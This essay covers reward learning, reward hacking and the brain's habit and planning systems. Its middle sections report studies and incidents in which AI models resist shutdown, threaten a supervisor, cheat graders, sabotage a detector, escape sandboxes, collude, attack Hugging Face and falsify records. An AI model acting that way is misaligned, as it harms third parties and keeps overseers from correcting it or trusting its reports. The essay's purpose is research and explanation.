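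The results about planners do not require tabular learning or unlimited exploration, because they concern what an objective rewards, not how the agent learns to achieve it. They do require that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the function, for example, the agent might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. The agent must also pursue the objective in the diagram. A trained network may have learned a different objective, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin.

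*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies the idea of judging the future by present values to neural agents that normally act without planning. When an experience brings a surprising reward, the agent trains two copies of itself, one with the experience and one without it. It then predicts how each copy would behave and scores the results with its current reward model and value function. The agent discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

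This stopped reward hacking in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, and final performance was close to that of agents trained on the true reward. One gridworld was a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch raised the reward for rocks. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

The method partly answers Everitt and Hutter's question, because it works with model-free learning algorithms but needs a world model to score the copies. In most of the tests, the researchers used the real environment's rules for this. In the tomato test, the method worked only when they supplied a model that tracked the tomatoes' true condition. It also needs some initial experience without hacking. In the task where they varied the amount of this experience, an agent that started with none did no better than an ordinary one.

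The guarantee is also limited, because if the agent's scores can be wrong by up to 5, a single experience that passes the check can lower the true return by as much as 10. The check also cannot distinguish tampering from correction. If the designers changed the reward on purpose, the agent would tend to discard the new experiences, because a policy that followed the new reward would score worse under the old one. The rock-collecting planner took its detour for the same reason.

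Reasoning language models are trained with policy gradients on the reward for a whole attempt, so the results for Q-learning do not apply to them. If some attempts earn 0 because an operator stops them, and others earn 1 because the model gets around the stop, training will reinforce getting around it. Some models already resist shutdown in tests, though it is unclear whether they learned to do so this way.

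*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the evidence, including an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88–95% of runs. Instructing the models to allow the shutdown reduced this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that the instruction took priority over every other.

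In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, eliminated the resistance in three models by also telling them that the way to comply was to keep asking for the next problem. Thorstad concludes that such results are weak evidence that models will resist a clear and well-explained request. That seems right for the maths test, where the models had conflicting instructions. His conclusion is less convincing for another experiment he describes, in which Claude 4 read fictional emails and threatened to reveal a supervisor's affair unless the supervisor cancelled its shutdown.

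These tests put already trained models into new situations, so they do not show what a model would learn from repeated interruptions during training. A model could also learn to resist shutdown from human writing, or from being rewarded for finishing long tasks, even if interruptions had never reduced its reward. Changing how the model learns from interruptions would not prevent resistance learned in these ways.

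## Training one agent on many reward signals

Developers rarely train a language model on a single reward. They train the same network on coding, mathematics, office work and conversation, each with its own grader, and some graders score safety as well as success. How developers combine these rewards affects which behaviour training favours, and may also affect what the agent pursues when nobody is grading it.

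### Three arrangements

In the first arrangement, one policy learns many tasks. The agent sees a description of the task in front of it, and only that task's reward counts. If task i comes up with probability pᵢ, and Gᵢ is the discounted return on it, training looks for the policy that maximises

p₁E[G₁] + p₂E[G₂] + … + pₙE[Gₙ]

In the second arrangement, developers score every action in several ways and add the scores. A household robot might earn points for speed and lose points for breakages. With weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the reward at each step is

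r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

and the agent maximises the expected discounted return of r, as if it had only one reward.

In the third arrangement, the agent keeps the rewards apart and learns a separate value function for each. A rule u combines the values only when the agent has to choose, so the agent maximises

u(V₁, V₂, …, Vₖ)

where Vᵢ is the expected discounted return from reward i alone. The rule can be a weighted sum, the lowest of the values, or anything else the designers prefer.

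The first two objectives both add rewards, but they create different conflicts. An agent that can tell a chess problem from a cooking question can learn to do well at both if its network is large enough. But an assistant whose every answer must be both helpful and safe often has to give up some of one for the other.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a large DeepMind project in which one policy learns many tasks. Software generates three-dimensional worlds and goals, such as standing near a purple cube or staying out of another player's sight. The agent reads a description of its goal and earns reward whenever the goal is met. DeepMind trained the agents with a model-free method on about 3.4 million tasks. The final agents earned at least some reward on nearly all the new test tasks that a person could do. DeepMind also examined the agents' worst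 results, because a high average can hide complete failure on some tasks.

Today's language models learn in a similar way from large collections of graded environments. A task's influence on training need not depend on the size of its reward. The group-based method that DeepSeek used for R1 divides each reward by the spread within its group, so rewarding a correct proof with 100 instead of 1 changes nothing. The task's influence depends more on how often it appears and how often the model's attempts at it differ in score.

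### A balanced policy that no weighted sum picks

Suppose developers have three candidate policies for an assistant. The first does whatever users ask, the second refuses nearly everything, and the third is moderately helpful and moderately safe.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Safety | Equal weights | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Refusing | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
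| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the compliant policy scores 10w, the refusing policy scores 10(1 − w), and the balanced policy scores 4 whatever the weights. The higher of the first two scores is always at least 5, so no choice of w makes the balanced policy score highest. A rule that maximises the lower of a policy's helpfulness and safety scores selects the balanced policy.

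Tuning the weights produces an abrupt switch instead of a compromise. With w at 0.49, the developers get the assistant that refuses, and at 0.51 they get the one that complies with everything. On a graph of the two scores, the balanced policy lies below the straight line between these extremes, so no choice of w gives it the highest weighted sum. If it had scored (6, 6), it would have had the highest sum for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

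An assistant that tosses a coin each morning to choose between the two extreme policies averages 5 on both scores. If the developers apply the lower-score rule to long-run averages, this assistant beats the balanced one, although it is completely unsafe on about half of all days. Developers who want every day to be reasonably safe therefore need to apply the rule to each day separately, so that the coin-tossing assistant's lower score is always 0 and the balanced policy wins.

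### Is one number enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Sutton, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup proposed that maximising reward in a rich environment could account for all the abilities associated with intelligence, including perception, language and social intelligence. A squirrel trying to avoid hunger, for instance, has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from finding them. The reward is a scalar (a single number), which they said "can represent weighted combinations of objectives".

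Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighting the objectives limits which solutions an agent can find, as it did with the balanced assistant. They agree that a scalar reward could produce some abilities, such as imitation, but think others involve trade-offs, as when a speaker wants to persuade someone without losing their trust. They also point out that animals have many separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and pain. Even if a scalar reward could produce general AI, they consider it too likely to lead to unsafe or unethical behaviour.

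The developers can still use a single number to reward the balanced assistant most. At the end of each day, they could use the lower of the two scores as the reward, so that the three policies earn 0, 0 and 4. The example therefore shows only that summing the rewards is not enough, which is a narrower claim than the reply's title makes.

This reward has to depend on the day's totals. Suppose the assistant's morning work scores (4, 0) and its afternoon work scores (0, 4). The lower total is 4, but using the lower score as the reward after each half of the day would give 0 both times. The agent therefore has to keep track of its totals so far to determine in the afternoon which score most needs improving.

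Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) had already given a more general argument in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Suppose an agent is rewarded only if its history is one in which it behaves as its user intends. If the agent can reliably produce such a history, the best policy under this reward behaves as intended. A suitable scalar reward therefore exists in principle, but the argument gives engineers no way to find it, since anybody who could list the right histories would already have solved most of the problem.

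One kind of preference cannot always be reduced to a single number. Designers might want safety to come first, with helpfulness only breaking ties. If both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the reward 11 × safety + helpfulness does this. If the scores can take any value in between, a gain in helpfulness can always outweigh a small enough loss of safety. With a weight of 1,000 on safety, for example, an agent would give up 0.001 points of safety for 2 points of helpfulness. Few designers would object to such a small loss, so this exception matters more in theory than in practice.

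### Values that people can read and adjust

The better argument for keeping rewards separate is that developers may later change how they weight them. Suppose an assistant must either publish a report or ask its user first. It expects publishing to bring rewards of 8 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, and asking to bring 5 and 6. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, publishing is worth 6.8 and asking 5.2, so it publishes. If the developers make the weights equal, publishing is worth 5 and asking 5.5, so it asks. An agent that had stored only the totals 6.8 and 5.2 could not calculate the new ones.

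These estimates still assume that the agent's later choices follow the old weights, and the successor representation has the same limitation. To address this, Vamplew and colleagues favour multi-policy learning, in which the agent follows the best policy for its present goals while also learning policies for other goals. It can then adapt almost immediately when its goals change.

The separate estimates also have to describe the same policy. Suppose an agent in a room can choose an action worth (10, 0) or one worth (0, 10). If engineers train each estimate by ordinary Q-learning, each one uses the action that is best for its own reward, so the room appears to be worth 10 + 10 = 20, even though each action is worth only 10 in total. Sarsa avoids this error because its target uses the action the agent actually takes.

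Byrnes's *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021) proposes using separate values to make an agent easier to understand and control. An engineer who sees that a plan has a value of 8 learns only that the agent favours it, but seeing that the 8 consists of 7 for human approval and 1 for finishing the task also tells the engineer something about why. People could control the agent by turning down the weight on one reward while it was running. Byrnes added later that year that the brain does roughly the same thing, which suggested that the method need not require too many resources for a general AI.

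The labels would identify the kind of reward an agent expects, but not how the agent plans to get it. A plan to deceive a supervisor and a plan to do good work could both have a high value for approval. The proposal would also work only for agents that use value estimates to choose their actions. A language model trained with PPO or DeepSeek's method generates text without using value estimates, so reweighting its rewards would have no effect until developers trained it again.

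### What a policy trained on many tasks pursues

A policy trained on many tasks might learn to follow instructions, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. It might also have no overall goal, only a set of habits that particular situations trigger, as shard theory suggests. These three policies could behave the same way in training.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) argue that training could well produce a policy that plans towards the wrong goal. They consider a large pretrained network that developers fine-tune with model-free reinforcement learning on a wide range of computer tasks, using a reward based on human feedback.

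Such a network could plan without an explicit world model, as the Sokoban player did. Because planning is especially useful on long tasks, Ngo and colleagues expect developers to choose networks that can plan, and they expect training to make those networks plan. The goals the network learns will depend on what accompanied reward in training.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that earned reward for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. In training there were more boxes than keys. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent kept collecting them, although most were now useless. If an agent like this planned with a world model, a more accurate model could make matters worse by helping it find more keys.

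A policy with enough general knowledge to understand how people train and test it can also choose to exploit a flawed reward only where it expects nobody to notice. If people penalise the cheating they catch, training then favours the cheating they miss. Ngo and colleagues present all this as a hypothesis about future systems, supported by early evidence.

Varied training should make many wrong goals less likely. Suppose a wrong goal, such as collecting keys, earns full reward in half of all kinds of environment. If developers train on 20 kinds chosen independently, the chance that it earns full reward in all of them is about one in a million. Moving the coin in CoinRun worked for the same reason.

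However, training in varied environments cannot rule out the goal of getting whatever the grader rewards, since that goal fits every environment. Suppose a developer trains a model in 1,000 environments. In 20 of them, a flaw gives cheating a reward of 1 and honest work 0. In the rest, honest work earns 1. A model that always does what its instructions intend averages 0.98, while one that seeks the grade averages 1. A model with a bundle of habits can also average 1 if it has learned to cheat in just those 20. Adding more environments with the same proportion of flaws would leave all three averages unchanged.

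Training on many tasks may also encourage grade-seeking less directly. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* suggests that such training teaches models to persist, to try unlikely solutions when they have nothing better, and possibly to think about how they will be evaluated. These habits also help with honest work. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026), models trained in four kinds of flawed environment often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

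An agent that seeks high grades should respond differently from one that acts on a bundle of habits when its beliefs about the grader change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded one coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

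The difference in how often the two copies used that style measures how strongly the model favors the grader. If one copy used it 70% of the time and the other 25%, the gap would be 45 percentage points. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the model showed little preference between the other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership. The late version's honesty also depended much more on whether the model believed graders rewarded honesty.

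The team checked the measure on a model that other researchers had trained to hack its rewards. That model's average gap on the same coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to care about what graders reward in general, beyond teaching it local tricks. But the measure doesn't show whether a model values the grade for itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training. The team also didn't test the finished o3, which had been through safety training as well.

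### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that learning to cheat at coding can change how a model behaves elsewhere. This suggests that a policy is more than a bundle of separate habits. The researchers taught a pretrained model ways to cheat on programming tests, either through synthetic documents or in its prompt. One trick was to end the program with a success signal before any test could fail. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding environments from Anthropic's real training that were vulnerable to these tricks.

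The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave on unrelated tests. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to hide harmful aims behind a friendly answer. When they asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

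Three remedies worked. The first was to prevent the model from learning to cheat. The second was to make safety training more varied by including situations unlike a chat. The third, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. A likely explanation is that cheating with permission doesn't train a model to break rules the way cheating against its instructions does.

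The size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the model and its training. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described the tricks, even though they were also asked not to. Their misbehaviour in other situations was weaker and less consistent than Anthropic had found. One of the worst models misbehaved an average of 12.8% of the time across six tests, mostly because of one test in which it framed a colleague 65% of the time.

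In two of the models, training on documents about cheating increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, so reward was not always the only cause. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also reports reward hacking that did not lead to the most serious kinds of misbehaviour.

Golechha and colleagues also found that a model penalised for moving away from its original policy still learned to cheat, but its chain of thought more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. This matters for monitoring because the penalty kept the model's explanations closer to its earlier behaviour than it kept its actions.

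### The incidents of 2026

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their sandboxes, which LeCun later called leaky, and attacked Hugging Face. The evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts to find out why. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had accidentally received tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way and were looking for a general method of getting a passing score anyway.

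METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, mentions less common reasons in a summary of the investigation, including finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining shared computing resources. The agents also tried to falsify records of their actions to make their cheating look legitimate, but they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

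This looks more like seeking a grade than following instructions, since agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Within hours they had found a way to produce answers that the real scorer would have accepted, but they mistakenly thought it would also check how they had obtained them. Much of what they did next was an attempt to get past that imagined check.

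Their cooperation is harder to explain as simple grade-seeking. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent interested only in its own score would normally avoid. Some may have felt they had little to lose, because they believed that seeing an answer too early had already disqualified them. The investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning and used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of it, so their account of the motives is approximate.

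In a separate set of incidents, Claude models broke into real systems during tests that they had been told were simulations. Anthropic examined four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they did. It attributed the incidents to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite clear evidence that they were real.

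Anthropic could not find a single cause for the biased reasoning. Milder forms of it appeared in roughly 2–4% of training episodes, but the rate did not rise during training, so reinforcement learning was not obviously rewarding it. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some of its models try to break out of sandboxes, a related behaviour, more than others do. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, none of eight released models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to hack rewards did so in 38% of runs. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also lists reward hacking among its lessons, as well as the danger that persistence can make misalignment worse.

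Developers can also use variety to teach restraint. Anthropic has built training environments in which the task is impossible and the model earns reward only if it accepts this and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. Anthropic left early versions of these environments out of Mythos 5's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained with more of these environments averaged about 2.8.

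A lower score could mean that the model has become more careful, or that it has learned that graders sometimes reward giving up. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may change only a model's beliefs about what earns reward. To find out which, developers could test each version twice, giving it opposite beliefs about whether graders reward stopping, and see whether the more restrained version still stops when it expects to lose reward for it.

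## How the brain combines habit, planning and reward

People are the best-known general agents. They act from habit, plan, and learn from many kinds of reward at once. If separate systems in the brain produce habits and plans, the brain is a working example of the hybrid that Millidge expects AI to become. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tested whether the systems are separate, using many of the same formulas that AI researchers use.

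### Working for food that has lost its appeal

The two-room building resembles a standard animal experiment called outcome devaluation. A hungry rat learns to press a lever and then enter a food tray to collect a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets unappealing, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the pellets with illness. Finally, they let the rat press the lever again but deliver no food, so it can't learn anything new about what pressing brings.

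*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews experiments in which rats learn to press a lever for food that is later devalued. After moderate training, the rats press much less once the food is devalued, as a planner would. After extensive training, they keep pressing, as a learner relying on cached values would.

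Brain damage can remove either pattern, which suggests that each system can take over when the other fails. Rats that lose the dopamine supply to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train. Rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, keep pressing after devaluation even if they have had only moderate training.

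Researchers have repeated the basic finding many times in animals and people, according to *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*. But long training does not always create a habit. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats that pressed a lever for alcohol still pressed less if they had just been given some, even after at least 100 training sessions. An animal can also act out of habit in only part of a task. The heavily trained mice in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021) kept pressing the lever for a devalued reward, but licked and checked for it less.

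### Trusting the less uncertain system

Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain runs a habit system and a planning system in parallel. In their model, each system estimates the value of an action and how uncertain that estimate is, and the brain uses the less uncertain estimate.

The planning system learns more from each experience, but each step of its search adds some error, since the brain has to take shortcuts such as ignoring some possibilities. The habit system learns slowly, as Q-learning does, but looking up a value adds almost no error. Neither system's estimates become completely certain, because the world may change and make old experience misleading.

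Suppose each step of search adds 5 units of uncertainty, a figure invented for illustration, like the others below. The planning system needs two steps to evaluate pressing the lever and one to evaluate entering the tray.

| Training | Action | Planning system's uncertainty | Habit system's uncertainty | System in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | lever | 20 + 10 = 30 | 50 | planning |
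| Extensive | lever | 5 + 10 = 15 | 12 | habit |
| Extensive | tray | 5 + 5 = 10 | 12 | planning |
| Extensive, two actions for two foods | lever | 8 + 10 = 18 | 25 | planning |

Daw, Niv and Dayan's simulations produced this pattern, which matches the experiments. Overtrained rats still enter the tray less often after devaluation, although there is less evidence for this. They also stay sensitive to devaluation when they have learned two actions for two different foods. According to the theory, this is because their experience is divided between the two actions, which hurts the slower learner more.

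This rule does not protect an animal from outdated habits. Devaluing the food doesn't change the value the habit system has stored for the lever, so the uncertainty of that value doesn't rise. The habit system can therefore stay in control even though its stored value is now wrong.

### The two-step task

Devaluation shows which system is in control, but both might influence the same choice. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task to measure both influences in people (*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011). On each of 201 trials, 17 participants chose between two symbols. One symbol led to one coloured screen 70% of the time and to another 30% of the time, and these odds were reversed for the other symbol. Each screen offered two further options, whose chances of paying money changed slowly.

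The most informative trials are those in which a rare transition leads to a win. Suppose a participant picks symbol A, which usually leads to the blue screen, but lands on the pink screen and wins. A purely model-free learner credits the win to A and becomes more likely to pick it again. A purely model-based learner raises its estimate of the pink screen's value and becomes more likely to pick B, because B usually leads there.

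If both screens were worth 0.5 before and the win raises pink to 0.7, the model-based learner calculates

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

A model-free learner might instead raise A to 0.7 and leave B at 0.5.

Both model-free and model-based values influenced the participants' choices. Daw and colleagues fitted a weighted average of the two, and the median weight was 61% for the model-free values and 39% for the model-based ones. With these weights, A is worth about 0.65 in the example and B about 0.55, so a typical participant would lean towards repeating the choice.

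Brain scans showed a similar mixture in the ventral striatum, a region researchers had associated with model-free learning. Its activity reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, and it reflected the model-based ones more strongly in people whose choices showed more planning. The two systems are therefore probably less separate in the brain than the 2005 theory assumed for simplicity.

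### Habit or confusion?

Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) argue in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that some of the apparent model-free learning comes from people misunderstanding the task. When they replaced the abstract instructions with a story that explained the rare transitions, participants' choices showed little, if any, simple model-free influence.

Early figures from this work appeared in Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* The median weight on planning was 76% with a story about magic carpets and 79% with one about spaceships, compared with 39% in the original experiment and 27% in a later one with 206 people. In the example above, a weight of 76% would be enough to make B the better choice.

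In simulations, the standard analysis wrongly classified pure planners as partly model-free when they had the wrong world model. One kind of planner treated a certain first symbol as unlucky and halved the value of whatever came next.

The dispute remains open because a larger repeat of the experiment, with 59 people and the improved instructions, again found a mixture. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* also points out that the original task gave people little incentive to plan, so a low weight on planning may show only that people did not think planning was worth the effort. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, report that the demands of the environment guide which strategy people use.

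### More than two systems

Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, argue that dividing behaviour into model-free and model-based is too coarse because each system can produce behaviour that looks like the other's. A model-free learner that combines what it sees now with what it remembers can respond to devaluation much as a planner would. A planner can look habitual if it fails to update its goal, uses the wrong world model or makes a mistake in its search. Somebody who repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss can look model-free while using only short-term memory. Collins and Cockburn recommend studying the components of learning and choice instead of assigning all behaviour to one of two systems.

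*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) reanalysed seven datasets from 594 people. In most of them, participants had to learn which of three responses went with each of two to six images. Model-free learning should make people less likely to repeat a mistake each time it goes unrewarded. People avoided their earlier mistakes when there were few images, but in four of the five datasets that included sets of six, their errors on those sets showed no sign that they had learned from earlier ones.

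The best explanation combined working memory, which learns fast but holds little, with a slow habit process that strengthens whatever a person does, right or wrong. In simulations, neither could learn a good policy alone, but together they could, because memory finds the right answer often enough for habit to copy mostly right answers. LeCun's proposed agent would form skills similarly, by training a policy to copy its planner. In both cases, the habit can also pick up the other system's mistakes.

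*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard account on 862 people who chose repeatedly among four options whose rewards drifted. The best conventional reinforcement learning model predicted 60.6% of choices by people it had not been fitted to, and a recurrent neural network predicted 68.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

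The team then kept the conventional model's structure but let neural networks learn any rule for updating its stored values. This raised its accuracy to only 60.8%, so a better update rule could not close the gap. People seem to remember more about the past than a single running value for each action.

*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) used AI to search for programs that predict human and animal choices. Its results suggest that the latest reward may overwrite the old value of the chosen action. If an option valued at 40 points yields 80, a conventional learner with a learning rate of 0.1 raises its value to 44, while overwriting raises it to 80.

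This recent evidence shows that behaviour can look like model-free reinforcement learning when something else produces it. It does not show that people plan more than researchers thought, since these tasks did not require looking several steps ahead.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

The best-known link between the brain and reinforcement learning is dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons use to send signals. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, traces the idea to work by Schultz and colleagues in 1997, which treated dopamine as a reward prediction error:

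error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The prediction error is the agent's new estimate of what it will receive minus its old one, much like the bracketed term in the Q-learning formula. Suppose a light always comes on before an animal gets juice worth 1, and ignore discounting. At first the animal doesn't expect the juice, so the juice produces an error of 1. Once the animal has learned the connection, the unexpected light produces the error of 1, and the juice produces 1 − 1 = 0. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is −1.

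Dopamine responses move in the same way, from rewards to the signals that predict them. Collins and Cockburn also cite experiments in which changing the activity of dopamine neurons was enough to make animals seek rewards in response to a cue. These experiments are good evidence that dopamine causes learning rather than merely accompanying it.

However, the dopamine signal seems to vary across the brain. Jensen describes a 2020 proposal by Dabney and colleagues that dopamine supports distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the range of possible rewards as well as the average. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A prediction that moves equally far after good and bad surprises of the same size settles around 5. One that moves three times as far after good surprises settles around 7.5, and one that moves three times as far after bad surprises settles around 2.5. An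 animal with all three predictions could distinguish this gamble from a guaranteed reward of 5.

Some dopamine signals may represent how unexpected an action was rather than reward. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* cites evidence for such a signal in one part of the striatum, where it strengthens the link between a situation and the action taken. Collins's habit process would need a signal of this kind.

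An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives further examples from other animals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different parts of the fly's learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note is closer to or further from an older tutor's song. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals.

### Where the rewards come from

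To calculate a prediction error, the brain needs a reward. Many innate rewards seem to depend on the hypothalamus and brainstem, regions below the cortex that learning changes much less. These regions help make food, warmth and company rewarding, and pain unpleasant.

The size of these rewards depends on the animal's condition. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* notes that water is worth more to a thirsty animal. Similarly, feeding a rat before the lever test devalues the pellets by reducing its hunger.

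Social drives have their own circuits. According to Asterisk, Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the mouse is reunited with others. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different hypothalamic circuit that helps control mating.

The essay also cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea that many specialised drives evolved there, but the evidence is indirect because these regions also control functions such as breathing and body temperature. Nobody has yet shown in detail how innate circuits produce complex human feelings such as shame or pride. Byrnes has a theory, which the essay supports but describes as "far from validated in its details".

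### From brains to machines

The brain shows that a general agent can combine habits, planning and many separate rewards, but not that a general AI has to. An animal must often act quickly and with little energy, whereas a developer with a data centre can run a long search. Millidge points out in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* that AI systems that combine habit and planning usually do so in a fixed way, while people shift flexibly between them. Reasoning models have since narrowed that difference.

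The brain's example does not show that combining habit, planning and reward is safe. People with broadly similar innate drives can become kind or cruel, and some become addicted to drugs that act on the brain's reward system.

The experiments may be more useful to AI developers than the brain's design. Engineers could give an agent a devaluation test by training it to produce some outcome, telling it that the outcome is now harmful, and watching what it does before it receives any new reward. Repeating the test during training would show whether the agent becomes harder to correct. Engineers would first need to check that the agent understood the change, because a misunderstanding could look like habit.

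## Brain-inspired designs and whether they would be safe

Some researchers want to model AI on the brain, and a few hope this would make it safer. "Brain-inspired" can mean copying how neurons signal, how the brain learns, or what makes people care about one another. A machine could copy any one of these without the others.

### Chips that copy neurons

Neuromorphic chips, such as Intel's Loihi, run spiking neural networks, in which artificial neurons send each other brief pulses as real neurons do. A simple artificial neuron collects charge, leaks some of it at every step, and sends a pulse when the charge reaches a threshold. If a neuron keeps 80% of its charge at each step, has a threshold of 1, and receives an input of 0.3 per step, its charge rises from 0.3 to 0.54, 0.73, 0.89, and then 1.01, so it sends a pulse on the fifth step. With an input of 0.1, the charge never rises above 0.5,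 so the neuron never sends one. Neurons use little energy when they aren't sending pulses, which is the main attraction of these chips.

None of this determines a network's goals. An engineer could run the cached learner from the two-room building on a spiking chip, and the learner would keep going left after the reward had gone. Cheaper hardware could affect safety indirectly by letting planners search further and more people run powerful systems, whatever those systems were for.

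### A learner and its teacher

Byrnes, a physicist by training who works at the research organisation Astera, uses "brain-like AGI" to mean a future general AI that learns by the same principles as the brain, whether its designers copy those principles or rediscover them. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he excludes spiking networks and exact emulations of a brain, and says that brain-like AGI need not have human-like drives. He expects its safety problems to resemble MuZero's more than a language model's.

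His design has two parts, a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem starts with almost no useful knowledge and learns throughout life. In people, it is mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It contains a world model, an actor that proposes plans, and a critic that estimates how good each plan is. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate and supplies the reward.

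Suppose a hungry person thinks of walking to a bakery. The world model predicts fresh bread, the critic assigns the plan a high value, and the person sets off. When the person eats, the steering subsystem produces a reward that depends on how hungry they are, and the critic corrects its estimate. In a machine, programmers would have to write the part that produces the reward.

Adam Marblestone, who works on both neuroscience and AI, argues in his Asterisk essay that this second part deserves much more study. AI researchers have made great progress with network architectures and learning rules, he says, but have hardly explored which training signals to use. Rewards for survival and reproduction alone would come too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution produced rewards for intermediate things, such as play, exploration and attention to faces. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and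 people learn to deceive each other, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure.

Innate circuits must somehow reward things that no gene could anticipate. Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires, even though the hypothalamus has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains many "Thought Assessors", circuits that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do.

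In Byrnes's account of laughter, for example, an innate circuit makes a baby laugh when it detects slight danger in an otherwise safe situation, such as tickling. A Thought Assessor learns which thoughts tend to come just before laughter. Years later, it can respond to a joke about an awkward meeting, which the innate circuit could not recognise. Byrnes suggests that there may be hundreds or thousands of these assessors. The critic is the one that predicts overall reward.

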